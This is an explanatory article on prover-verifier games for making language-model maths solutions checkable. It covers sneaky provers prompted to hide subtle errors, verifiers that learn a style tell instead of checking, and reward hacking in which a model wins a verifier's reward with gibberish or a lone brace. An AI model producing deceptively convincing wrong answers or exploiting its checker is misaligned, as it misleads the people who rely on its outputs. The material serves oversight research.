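# Separable prover styles in adversarial training: how verifiers learn to recognise style instead of checking correctness

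## How a verifier is trained against helpful and sneaky provers

A prover-verifier game trains two machine-learning models against each other. The prover writes a solution to a problem and tries to get the verifier to accept it. The verifier, usually a much weaker model, scores how likely the solution is to be correct. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI applied it to language models that solve school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. In their version, the prover is sometimes rewarded for convincing solutions that are correct and sometimes for convincing solutions that are incorrect, and the verifier has to tell which are correct. This is meant to teach the verifier to find mistakes. But if the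 prover writes correct solutions in one style and incorrect ones in another, the verifier can tell them apart by style without checking any steps, and its high accuracy is then little evidence that it can find mistakes.

### Why use a weak model to check a strong one

Unlike school maths, most of the work that people would like to give a strong model has no answer key, so someone has to judge the solution by reading it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) starts from the premise that as language models grow more capable, it matters more that less capable systems, including people, can check what they produce.

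When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get answers right, its solutions became largely unintelligible late in training, although they still ended in the right number. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds for each solution, judged them more slowly and less accurately than they judged the model's solutions from before this training. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that the contractors made nearly twice as many errors.

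The remedy was to reward the strong model for solutions that a small model can check, in the hope that people could check them too. A small model is an inexpensive substitute for a hurried human reader, and researchers can vary its size to see how much the gap in ability between the two models matters. The method assumes that judging a solution takes less ability than finding one.

The gap in pretraining compute between prover and verifier can be too large or too small. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. When the verifier was ten times smaller still, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When it was as large as the prover, it stopped becoming more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a model similar to itself, though they could not rule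 out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

### Completeness and soundness

Computer scientists have described this situation since the 1980s as an interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a trusted verifier with limited computing power that a statement is true. The system is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement, and sound if no prover, even a dishonest one, can convince the verifier of a false statement, except with some small probability.

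For language models, let $x$ be a problem, $z$ a proposed solution and $v(x,z)$ the verifier's score, which Kirchner and colleagues call convincingness and which lies between 0 and 1 in their theory. The prover should write correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role, and in both it should convince the verifier. Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and scores 1 each time. Soundness means that an incorrect solution scores 0, whichever prover of the same model family wrote it. Soundness is restricted to one family because the verifier only has to withstand the kind of model people will be taking answers from.

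Kim and Lee object that this definition of completeness combines two requirements, correctness and checkability. A model can fail on some problems and still write checkable solutions to the ones it gets right. Their definition requires only that the verifier accept the prover's correct solutions, regardless of how often the prover is correct. That seems the better definition, since every model sometimes errs.

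No neural network meets either condition exactly. *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that a language-model verifier near the limit of its competence may reject a good argument, which violates completeness, or miss a flaw, which violates soundness. Kirchner and colleagues therefore settle for a verifier that accepts most of the helpful prover's correct solutions and few of the incorrect ones that an adversary finds with limited training.

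Soundness is the harder of the two to establish, because it is a claim about every prover of the allowed kind and an experimenter can only try some. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports a stress test in which Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to difficult science questions before a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, which had no special training for the task. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. The number rose to 18 when the prover's instructions added that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defence should stay convincing. These rates are low, but they cover only two fixed strategies, and a prover that adapted to this particular verifier might do much better. Prover-verifier training includes a prover that adapts in this way.

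### The original game: one prover that always argues for "yes"

Anil and colleagues worked with decision problems, where the answer is yes or no. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, and the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers "yes", whatever the true answer. So the same prover helps the verifier when the true answer is "yes" and works against it when the true answer is "no".

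One task shows how this training can produce a sensible protocol. Each image is a ten-by-ten grid of red and blue cells containing one small plus sign, and the verifier must decide whether the plus is blue. The verifier can look at only part of the image and depends on the prover to tell it where to look. The trained prover sends the coordinates of the blue plus if there is one, and otherwise those of the patch that most resembles one. The verifier looks there, accepts if it finds a blue plus, and rejects if it doesn't.

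Adversarial training makes the verifier careful. Anil and colleagues trained a second verifier with a prover that always argued for the true answer. They then froze both verifiers and kept training the provers to see whether they could fool the verifiers. The verifier from the adversarial game kept perfect precision, meaning that every image it accepted did have a blue plus. The verifier trained with the cooperative prover had zero precision because it had learned to trust the prover's claims without checking them.

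Whether the game leads to a sound verifier in theory depends on which player commits to its strategy first. Anil and colleagues also warned that in practice a verifier can be accurate during training because it has picked up the prover's "tell", a feature of its messages that correlates with the right answer but proves nothing. The prover can see the image, so its messages can differ between the two cases in many irrelevant ways.

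### The OpenAI version: one language model with two roles

A prover that always argues for "yes" makes little sense for a maths problem with an open answer. The verifier instead judges whether a given solution is correct, and for any problem the prover could write either a correct or an incorrect one. Kirchner and colleagues choose between the two at random. For each problem, the training procedure assigns the prover a helpful role (write a correct solution) or a sneaky role (write an incorrect one) with equal probability.

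A single language model from the GPT-4 family acts as both the helpful and the sneaky prover, and only the prompt differs. In both prompts, the researchers ask for a detailed, step-by-step explanation that would help someone learn school maths. For the sneaky role, they add a paragraph that switches on a "dishonest mode". In it, they tell the model to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not to point it out, and they threaten negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious or the answer stays the same.

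In the original game, whether the prover helps or deceives depends on the truth about the problem. In this version, the role is independent of the problem, so the same problem can receive both an honest and a dishonest solution, and any difference between the two texts must come from how the model writes for each role.

### One round of checkability training

Kirchner and colleagues call their procedure checkability training. In each round, they train the verifier and then the prover. They added 100,000 synthetic problems to a standard collection of grade-school maths problems, then split the combined set randomly in half, using one half to train the verifier and the other to train the prover.

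We can follow the process using a problem that OpenAI published with several solutions. Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. How old is the father? The answer is 45. Suppose this problem is in the verifier's half.

In the first round nobody has played any role yet. The untrained prover writes many solutions to the problem, some of them wrong through ordinary mistakes, and a program marks each as correct or incorrect by comparing its final answer with the key. (A solution with muddled reasoning and a lucky answer therefore counts as correct.) The verifier then learns from comparisons between a correct solution $z^{+}$ and an incorrect solution $z^{-}$ to the same problem. Its score, written $V$ at this stage, may be any number, positive or negative, and training makes the following loss as small as possible:

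$$
L(V) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(V(x,z^{+}) - V(x,z^{-})\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x,z)^2\big]
$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a statistical model of contests between pairs. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1, which one reads as the verifier's estimate that the first solution is the better one. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the training data. In words: for each pair, take the probability that the verifier assigns to the correct ranking, and penalise the verifier more the lower that probability is. If the correct solution scores 2 points higher, the probability is about 0.88 and the penalty 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the penalty 2.13. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, but the accompanying text makes clear that training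 maximises the likelihood of the correct ranking.)

The second term, with its small weight $\lambda$, keeps the scores centred on zero. Without it, adding any constant to all the scores for a problem would leave the loss unchanged. The choice of loss seems to matter little. In preliminary experiments, Kirchner and colleagues found this one interchangeable with the more usual cross-entropy loss, which judges solutions one at a time and which Kim and Lee use in their version. Both losses depend only on scores and labels, so a verifier that multiplies 5 by 9 and a verifier that has noticed some habit of phrasing incur the same loss if they assign the same scores.

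The researchers then freeze the verifier and train the prover on the other half of the problems. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions, the verifier scores them, and the program checks the final answers. Reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model's rewarded outputs more likely, then adjusts the prover. Broadly, a solution earns reward when it convinces the verifier and is correct, for the helpful role, or incorrect, for the sneaky role, though the exact formula matters a good deal. A small penalty keeps the prover from drifting too far from its starting point.

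After training, the prover writes new solutions to Shawna's problem, which is in the verifier's half of the problems. In OpenAI's first-round example, the helpful solution calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 3 = 9 and her father's as 5 × 9 = 45. The sneaky solution follows the same steps in almost the same words but gives the last multiplication, 5 × 9, as 36. Both solutions become training data for the next verifier, which must learn to score the helpful one higher. Their wording differs little, so a verifier that ranks them correctly has probably looked at the arithmetic.

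Both models return to their initial weights before the next round, so only the solutions carry over. The new prover's solutions replace some of the old ones in the verifier's training data. Because the new verifier has seen false products like the one above, the prover must find another way to deceive it. One sneaky solution from the third round contains no arithmetical errors. It multiplies Aliya's age by five where the problem calls for three, gets 15 for Shawna, and correctly computes 5 × 15 = 75. To catch this error, a verifier must compare the solution with the problem.

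Training ends when the sneaky prover no longer finds incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. OpenAI reports that, with the reward formula that worked best, the helpful prover achieved half the performance gain that training for correct answers alone would have brought, while people could still judge its solutions accurately.

### Two authors

All of this depends on what the verifier learns from the solutions it is trained on. After the first round, many of them come from a prover that was rewarded for writing correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. Kirchner and colleagues point out in an appendix that the label "correct" then correlates closely with the role in which the prover wrote the solution.

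ROC AUC is the usual measure for questions like how well a verifier could do using authorship alone. It is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. In the example from Google's *Classification*, a spam filter with an AUC of 1 always rates a random spam email as more likely to be spam than a random legitimate one, while a filter with an AUC of 0.5 does no better than a coin flip.

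The researchers want the verifier to learn correctness, but they train it on solutions from two provers, one mostly right and the other mostly wrong. Suppose, to use invented but plausible figures, that 90 of 100 helpful solutions are correct and 10 of 100 sneaky ones are. The data are then balanced, with 100 correct solutions and 100 incorrect. A verifier that accepted every helpful solution and rejected every sneaky one would classify 180 of the 200 solutions correctly without checking any maths, and its ROC AUC for correctness would be 0.9, counting ties as half.

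## What it means to recognise style instead of checking, and which failures it is confused with

Anil and colleagues borrowed the word "tell" from poker for their warning about verifiers that are accurate in training. In poker, a tell is a habit that gives away a player's hand. An opponent who notices it can play well without working out the odds, until the player drops the habit.

One of their tasks shows the difference between a tell and a proof. The prover sees a bit, 0 or 1, and sends the verifier one symbol. The verifier must name the bit, and the prover always wants it to answer "1". The prover can't send "1" when the bit is 0 or "0" when the bit is 1, but it can send any other symbol in either case. So the symbol "1" proves that the bit is 1. A prover might instead happen to send "5" when the bit is 1 and "9" when the bit is 0. A verifier that relies on this habit names every bit correctly,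 but nothing prevents the prover from sending "5" when the bit is 0, and it would gain by doing so.

A tell is a feature of a prover's output that lets a verifier reach the right verdict without checking the solution. Unlike a proof, it works only while the prover keeps its habits.

### Where style ends and content begins

Style features are the natural candidates for a tell in written solutions. They are properties of a text that a writer can change without changing whether the solution is correct. Kirchner and colleagues published a sneaky solution that shows both style and content. In the problem, Tom and Jerry want to paint 1,150 square feet and split the cost equally, and a gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution repeats every area with its units, announces each step and finishes with a little algebra to divide the bill. But it gives 1150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875,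 so Tom and Jerry buy four gallons when three would be enough, and each pays $100 instead of $75. The repeated units and announcements are style because a correct solution could have them or lack them, while the 3.25 is content because rewording the solution would not correct it.

A verifier that only redid the divisions would catch this error. It would miss the sneaky solution to Shawna's problem that multiplies Aliya's age by the wrong number but makes no arithmetic mistake. Such a verifier checks only part of a solution, but a prover can't get a false quotient past it by changing how the solution is written.

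Some features, such as skipped steps, are harder to classify. Suppose a solution to Shawna's problem says that she is 9 and then gives her father's age as 45 without showing the multiplication. Adding the missing step wouldn't change the answer, so the omission is a matter of style, at least where a program grades only the final answer. But it also makes the solution harder to check, because the reader has to do the multiplication. A verifier that lowers its score for this reason is being cautious, which reduces completeness somewhat. If it lowers the score because sneaky solutions tend to skip steps, it is using a tell. One way to distinguish the two is to add the missing step to an incorrect solution. If the score rises when "5 × 9 = 36" is added, the verifier was responding to the omission rather than the arithmetic.

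Hedged wording is harder to classify because it can be style and still carry information about correctness. "The father is probably 45" gives the same answer as "the father is 45", so "probably" is style, whereas "at least 45" makes a different claim and belongs to the content. But if a prover hedges when it is unsure, its hedged answers will be wrong more often, and a verifier that marks them down will beat chance even among solutions by a single author. That verifier is still using a tell rather than checking, because it relies on the prover's own confidence, and a prover rewarded for convincing solutions can delete the word.

 

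Length can also be either a matter of style or something a verifier uses to check. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only for correct answers, its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. A verifier could check such a solution by comparing the derivations. In their run with the smallest verifier, a solution to Shawna's problem opens with a long string of promises to define useful concepts and notations, and ends with the answer 385 dollars. The padding is only style, but a verifier that rejects the solution because it gives an age in dollars has made a small check, since that unit is wrong in any wording. A list of forbidden features therefore can't settle whether a verifier checks, because that depends on how the verifier uses them.

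### A verifier that is right 92.5% of the time

In this variation on the earlier invented figures for two provers, the sneaky prover is slightly better at its task. The helpful prover is right 90% of the time and the sneaky prover is wrong 95% of the time. Each writes 100 solutions. The verifier recognises the author from the style, accepts every solution by the helpful prover and rejects every solution by the sneaky one.

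| Solutions | Number | Verdict while the styles differ | Verdict once the sneaky prover copies the helpful style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, correct | 90 | accept (right) | accept (right) |
| Helpful, incorrect | 10 | accept (wrong) | accept (wrong) |
| Sneaky, correct | 5 | reject (wrong) | accept (right) |
| Sneaky, incorrect | 95 | reject (right) | accept (wrong) |
| Right verdicts | 200 | 185 (92.5%) | 95 (47.5%) |

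While the styles differ, the verifier accepts 90 of the 95 correct solutions and only 10 of the 105 incorrect ones, so it looks fairly complete and fairly sound even though it misses every error the helpful prover makes. Those errors matter most because people will take their answers from the helpful prover after training, and the verifier is useless for checking those answers. If the sneaky prover copies the helpful style, accuracy drops to 47.5%, below the 52.5% that a verifier would get by rejecting everything.

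With these figures, a verifier that uses the tell would gain little if training added some checking. Suppose the verifier can also check solutions, and its check gives the right result 85% of the time, whoever the author is. Among the helpful solutions, the check fails 13.5 of the 90 correct ones, on average, and 8.5 of the 10 incorrect ones. Most helpful solutions that fail the check are therefore correct, so the verifier does best to accept them anyway. Among the sneaky solutions, 4.25 correct ones and 14.25 incorrect ones pass on average, so it does best to reject those too. The check therefore changes no verdicts. It would have to be right more than 90% of the time to change verdicts on helpful solutions, and more than 95% of the time to change them on sneaky ones.

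The scores would still improve a little, though the verdicts would not. The best estimate that a helpful solution is correct is 0.98 if it passes the check and 0.61 if it fails, and the training loss rewards a verifier for scoring the two cases differently. Reliance on a tell is therefore a matter of degree, and a verifier with some ability to check can still base nearly every verdict on the author's style.

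### Three conditions

Kirchner and colleagues argue in their appendix that a verifier may fail to learn a general way of judging correctness if other attributes of the solutions correlate strongly with correctness and are easier to predict. Applied to two provers, this comes to three conditions, which must all hold:

1. Role predicts correctness: the helpful prover is right much more often than the sneaky one.
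2. Style predicts role: the two write in recognisably different ways.
3. Style is easier to learn than correctness.

A short formula shows how role and style combine. Let $q_H$ and $q_S$ be the shares of correct solutions from the helpful and the sneaky prover, and let $p(s)$ be the probability that a solution in style $s$ comes from the helpful one. If style reveals nothing about correctness beyond who the author is, then

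$$
P(\text{correct} \mid s) = q_H\,p(s) + q_S\,(1 - p(s)) = q_S + (q_H - q_S)\,p(s).
$$

In the example, this is $0.05 + 0.85\,p(s)$. A solution in an unmistakably helpful style has a 90% chance of being correct, and one in an unmistakably sneaky style has a 5% chance.

If both provers are right equally often in the verifier's training data, the factor $q_H - q_S$ is zero, and style doesn't help the verifier predict correctness, however different the two styles are. If the shares of correct solutions stay as they are but both provers write in the same style, $p(s)$ is one half for every text and the estimate is always 0.475. The verifier then has to use something other than style to do better.

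The formula leaves out ease of learning because it describes the data, while ease of learning affects what training finds. A verifier that could learn to check perfectly as easily as it learns the styles would get all 200 verdicts right and gain nothing from the tell. As the calculation with the 85% check shows, making checks somewhat easier isn't enough, because the tell still helps as long as the checks are less reliable than it is. That is likely when a small verifier judges a much stronger prover.

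In the actual training, the rewards are designed to link a prover's role to the correctness of its solutions. Kirchner and colleagues also found that a very small classifier could often tell the two roles apart, which supports the claim that style predicts role and suggests that this relationship is easy to learn. They hypothesise the last step, that solutions from fully separated provers do not make the verifier more robust. Their data include a partial safeguard, because some of the verifier's training solutions still come from the untrained prover, which had no role, and knowing how helpful and sneaky solutions look does not help the verifier rank those.

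### Mode collapse

People who know generative adversarial networks (GANs) may take all this for mode collapse. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real. They compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. If $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $p_g(x)$ are the probability densities of a sample $x$ under the real data and under the generator, the best possible discriminator is

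$$
D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}.
$$

When each role contributes the same number of solutions, $p(s)$ has exactly this form, with the helpful prover in place of the real data and the sneaky prover in place of the generator. A verifier that relies on a tell is in effect a GAN discriminator for the two provers.

Mode collapse, however, happens to the generator. A mode is a peak in a distribution, or loosely, one common kind of output. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator trained for too long without updates to the discriminator may turn too many different noise inputs into the same output, which they called "the Helvetica scenario". The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common, as when a generator produces many images with the same colours or several views of the same dog. In a toy experiment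 reproduced there, the data form several clusters, and the generator produces one cluster at a time, moving on whenever the discriminator learns to reject it. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still calls mode collapse the central concern with adversarial training. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) extends the term beyond GANs to any generative model whose outputs are less diverse than expected.

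Each prover may well go through something similar. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* explains that the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator is to turn every input into the one sample the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Checkability training also holds the verifier fixed while the prover learns. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that in one of their less successful runs the two roles quickly settled into "different modes with distinct styles".

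When provers lose variety in adversarial training, the loss is usually mild. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) distinguishes generators that miss some modes of the data from generators that reach every mode but show little variety within each. A prover that uses the same layout for every answer resembles the second kind, since it still has to answer all the problems.

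The harm comes from a difference between the provers' styles, which lets the verifier identify the author without checking the maths. Loss of variety is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Suppose both provers collapse into the same style, so that every solution has three numbered lines and a final answer. The verifier can't identify the author from the style, so it has to look at the maths. Now suppose each prover uses ten layouts, and no layout occurs in both sets. Neither prover has collapsed, but a verifier that learns all twenty layouts can identify every author.

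### Distributions that do not overlap

A different result about GANs is a closer counterpart to that gap. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) asked why discriminators become almost perfect in practice when standard theory implies a limit on how well they can do. They proved that if real and generated samples lie in two separate regions, each closed and bounded, some discriminator classifies all of them correctly.

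The result also extends to regions that meet, as long as both have fewer dimensions than the space around them and don't line up along a stretch. For example, two straight lines that cross on a sheet of paper share only one point, so the position of a point picked at random on either line almost certainly reveals which line it came from.

Arjovsky and Bottou's experiment suggests that such a discriminator is also easy to find. They trained an image generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze it, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy rose to 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps. It did so even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images they describe as remarkably good.

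The theorems suggest that two sets of prover solutions can look much alike to a human reader and still be easy for a model to separate. They don't carry over directly, because they concern continuous spaces and text consists of discrete symbols. They also guarantee only that a perfect discriminator exists, not that a given small verifier would find it.

The two failures also affect different models. A GAN's discriminator is supposed to recognise the source of a sample, so a perfect one works as intended. The generator is the one that stops improving, because the discriminator's output is flat around each sample and gives it almost no indication of what to change. A verifier is supposed to judge correctness, so if it becomes perfect at recognising the source instead, the verifier itself has learned the wrong task.

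"Mode collapse" is a misleading name for the whole failure, though it may describe what happens to each prover along the way. Kirchner and colleagues call it separation, which is better because the verifier exploits the difference between the two provers' styles. That name also suggests a different remedy, which is to make the styles overlap. More variety from each prover helps only if it increases that overlap.

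### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, a model finds outputs that earn a high score from a fixed scorer without deserving it. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, observed this with verifiers for maths answers. These verifiers had an easier task than those in a prover-verifier game because they could see the reference answer and only had to decide whether the model's answer matched it. A rule-based program first compared the two answers, and a language model then rechecked any answers the program rejected.

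Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to give better second opinions on whether answers were correct. On a fixed set of examples, it recognised 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. They then used it as a verifier to train another model by reinforcement learning. After about 450 iterations, the reward from the verifier surged, but scores from GPT-4o, which served as an independent judge, did not, and later fell steeply. The second model had learned to output a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long run of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. At its best, the second model averaged 55.6 on standard maths tests, compared with 55.0 when trained with the rules alone and 57.3 when the second opinions came from a model without the fine-tuning.

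The same thing can happen in a prover-verifier game while the verifier is frozen. Kirchner and colleagues published a high-scoring sneaky solution that answers a question about lemonade sales with several paragraphs about the word "lemonade" and the seller's motives, and almost no arithmetic.

A tell arises at the other stage of training, when the verifier learns from the provers' fixed solutions, and it can arise even if neither prover has found a trick. The symptoms also differ. Huang and colleagues detected the hacking because the verifier's reward diverged from the independent judge's. In the worked example, the verifier accepts 100 of the 200 solutions and 95 are correct, so comparing averages would not reveal a problem.

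Resistance to hacking also doesn't show that a verifier is free of tells. Huang and colleagues tried simple tricks on many verifiers. Their fine-tuned verifier, which writes out its reasoning before the verdict, accepted 35% of the wrong answers that came with an opening such as an assurance that the answer was correct. A verifier that gives only a verdict accepted 0.2% of them, and it also withstood a full run of reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on bare verdicts teaches a verifier to ignore irrelevant features of the text. That may hold for stray symbols, but in the data from two separated provers, an author's style predicts the verdict very well, so training on verdicts would teach the verifier to use it.

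One failure can also lead to the other, because the next prover can exploit a tell that the verifier has learned. In the worked example, a sneaky prover that copied the helpful style would get all its incorrect solutions accepted. Training rewards the sneaky prover for convincing the verifier, which favours copying, so a tell can last only if something in the training keeps the two styles apart.

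## How the prover's reward drives the two styles apart

The formula for the prover's reward can keep the styles apart. Kirchner and colleagues tried two formulas with the helpful and sneaky roles. A very small classifier could tell the two provers apart throughout training under one formula, but under the other it could do so in the early rounds and hardly at all in the last. This 2024 result, from models of the GPT-4 family, is still the main direct evidence that provers' styles separate in this kind of training.

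### Two reward formulas

Both formulas reward the helpful prover for convincing solutions with correct answers and the sneaky prover for convincing solutions with incorrect ones. They differ in whether the answer or the convincingness comes first.

Correctness-Gated Convincingness (CGC) gives priority to the answer. If the answer fits the role, the solution earns the verifier's score $V(x,z)$. Otherwise it earns a fixed penalty:

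$$
R_{\text{CGC}}(z) =
\begin{cases}
V(x,z) & \text{if the answer fits the role}\\
-2 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Kirchner and colleagues chose −2 because almost all of the verifier's scores are higher. Even a very unconvincing solution that fits the role therefore earns more than one that doesn't.

Signed Relative Convincingness (SRC) gives priority to convincing the verifier. The prover writes a batch of $b$ solutions to the same problem in the same role, and the training procedure subtracts the batch's average score from each score:

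$$
V'(x,z_i) = V(x,z_i) - \frac{1}{b}\sum_{j} V(x,z_j)
$$

A solution that scores above the average earns its centred score $V'$, with a plus sign if the answer fits the role and a minus sign if it doesn't. Every other solution earns −1, whether or not its answer fits:

$$
R_{\text{SRC}}(z_i) =
\begin{cases}
+V'(x,z_i) & \text{if } V'(x,z_i) > 0 \text{ and the answer fits the role}\\
-V'(x,z_i) & \text{if } V'(x,z_i) > 0 \text{ and it does not}\\
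-1 & \text{if } V'(x,z_i) \le 0
\end{cases}
$$

Under SRC, a sneaky solution that is wrong but unconvincing earns −1, while a correct one that scores just above the average loses almost nothing. This breaks the assumption in the researchers' theory that a solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't. CGC satisfies the assumption, apart from a difference in the range of the scores. The researchers broke it on purpose in SRC to put convincingness first, and found that training went better.

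### One sneaky batch under both formulas

Suppose the sneaky prover writes three solutions to the problem about Shawna's father, who is 45. The first is correct, the second is garbled and ends in a meaningless number, and the third is polished and gives 36. If their scores are 1.5, −1 and 0.5 (invented numbers), the batch average is 0.33.

| Sneaky solution | Verifier's score | Centred score | CGC reward | SRC reward |
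|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.5 | 1.17 | −2 | −1.17 |
| Garbled, wrong | −1 | −1.33 | −1 | −1 |
| Polished, wrong | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

Both formulas reward the polished error most and the correct solution least, but they differ in how much they reward the garbled error. Under CGC, a prover that replaces the correct solution with the garbled error gains 1, which is 40% of what it would gain with the polished error. Under SRC, it gains only 0.17, or about an eighth of what it would gain with the polished error.

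The contrast is greater if the sneaky prover still gets most answers right, as it may early in a round. In a batch of ten with eight correct solutions that score 1.5 each, plus the same garbled and polished errors, the average score is 1.15. Under SRC, each correct solution earns −0.35 and both errors earn −1, so for now the prover does better by answering correctly. An error is worthwhile only if it scores above the average, which in this batch means nearly as high as a correct solution. The CGC rewards are the same as before because they don't depend on the rest of the batch, and the garbled error earns more than any correct solution. Reinforcement learning would tend to make garbled errors more common under CGC and less common under SRC.

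If we hold the batch average fixed, replacing a correct sneaky solution with a garbled one that scores $V$ changes the prover's reward by $V + 2$ under CGC, which is positive for practically every score. Under SRC, the change is $c - 1$, where $c$ is the centred score of an above-average correct solution, so the reward falls unless the correct solution scores more than one point above the average.

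The helpful role has the same bias in reverse. Under CGC, a clumsy correct solution that scores −1 earns more than a polished mistake, which earns −2. SRC can rank them the other way round: in a batch with an average of 0.33, it would give the clumsy solution −1 and a polished mistake with a score of 0.5 only −0.17. In both roles, CGC therefore favours getting the required kind of answer first, in any style, and working on the style later.

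This could push the provers toward different styles. Writing a wrong solution takes no skill, but making it read like a correct one takes some. A sneaky prover under CGC can escape the penalty with crude errors. Once nearly all its answers are wrong, it can earn more only by raising its score, starting from whatever style it has by then. Meanwhile, the helpful prover raises its own scores, starting from correct solutions. The formula doesn't compare the two provers' styles, so they can settle into different ones that the verifier scores equally highly.

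Under SRC, the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions compete with its own correct solutions to the same problem. The prover can win by copying a correct solution and changing a number, as in the published solution that gives 5 × 9 as 36. This leaves little difference in style for a verifier to detect.

The training curves fit the first part of this account. Kirchner and colleagues observed that under CGC the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly, while its convincingness rose more slowly than under SRC. They hypothesised that the two roles then settled into distinct styles, and trained classifiers to test this.

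### How easily a classifier can name the role

The classifier, which Kirchner and colleagues call a discriminator, reads a solution and predicts whether the prover wrote it in the helpful or the sneaky role. They saved a copy of the prover every 400 optimisation steps and trained a new discriminator for each copy, on a small dataset balanced between the two roles. They report each discriminator's ROC AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

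Under SRC, the provers became easy to separate after a few steps, and the AUC was close to 1 by the end of the first round. Separability declined over the following rounds, and the AUC stayed close to 0.5 for the whole last round. Under CGC, the provers remained highly separable throughout training.

The high values are striking because the two provers are the same model with the same weights. The extra paragraph in the sneaky prompt was enough to make the model switch between two recognisable ways of writing. Training in one role may still affect how the model behaves in the other. The helpful prover's accuracy drops at the end of each SRC round, and the researchers suspect this is because it shares weights with the sneaky prover.

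A discriminator this small is unlikely to have worked through the maths, so it probably relied mostly on the surface of the text. Kirchner and colleagues don't list the features it used, but an incorrect solution from the earliest round suggests what they might be. The problem asks how long John's third exam takes if he takes three exams in three hours, the first takes 45 minutes, and the second takes twice as long. The solution adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracts to get 33. The correct answer is 45. The solution is also full of fragments and restatements. Most of its lines begin with "So" or "And", and one sentence is just the word "And". The verifier still gave it a high score. If many sneaky solutions read like this and few helpful ones do, the number of short sentences would be a strong clue to the prover's role.

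An AUC near 1 is strong evidence that the styles are separate, because even a crude classifier could distinguish them. An AUC near 0.5 is weaker evidence that they overlap, because a larger classifier, one with more training data, or the verifier itself might detect differences that this classifier missed.

The low AUC values in the last SRC round may also understate how recognisable the wrong solutions are, because the discriminator compared the two roles and a sneaky prover doesn't always write wrong solutions. In later SRC rounds, the sneaky prover took more and more steps before its accuracy fell below 10%. While it still answers mostly correctly, it does much the same job as the helpful prover and may write like it for that reason alone. Suppose that 90% of its solutions were correct and looked exactly like helpful ones, and that the other 10% were wrong and recognisable at a glance.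 The AUC would be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, which is close to guessing even though every wrong solution would be easy to recognise.

The same effect widens the gap between the two formulas. Under CGC, the sneaky prover's accuracy falls quickly until nearly all of its solutions are wrong, and the AUC can then approach 1 if those solutions look different from the helpful prover's. A fair comparison of the formulas would require training the discriminator only on wrong sneaky solutions and correct helpful ones.

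Kirchner and colleagues have some independent evidence that the wrong solutions themselves changed under SRC. They asked GPT-4 to rate the validity of small portions of each sneaky solution. The average rating rose from round to round, while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. So the later solutions were mostly sound, with the error confined to one place. The ratings reflect content more than style, but most portions of a text like the one about John's exams would be unlikely to get good ratings. Some of the decline in separability is therefore probably real.

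### What happened in training under CGC

In each CGC round, Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover until its incorrect sneaky solutions scored as high on average as its correct helpful ones, and fewer than 5% of its sneaky solutions were correct. The prover starts each round from the same weights, so the number of steps this takes is a rough measure of how hard the verifier is to fool.

If each new verifier learned to find the errors that had fooled earlier ones, the number of steps the sneaky prover needs should rise. Under CGC, it fell from round 1 to round 3 and began to rise only from round 5. Under SRC, it rose as the rounds went on. The reported CGC run used a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, the same ratio as in the main SRC experiment.

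At the end of each CGC round, the verifier gave wrong sneaky solutions the same average score as correct helpful ones, yet the separability results show that a much cruder classifier could still tell the two roles apart. The sneaky prover must therefore have found a different way of writing that the verifier scored just as highly, rather than closely copying the helpful style.

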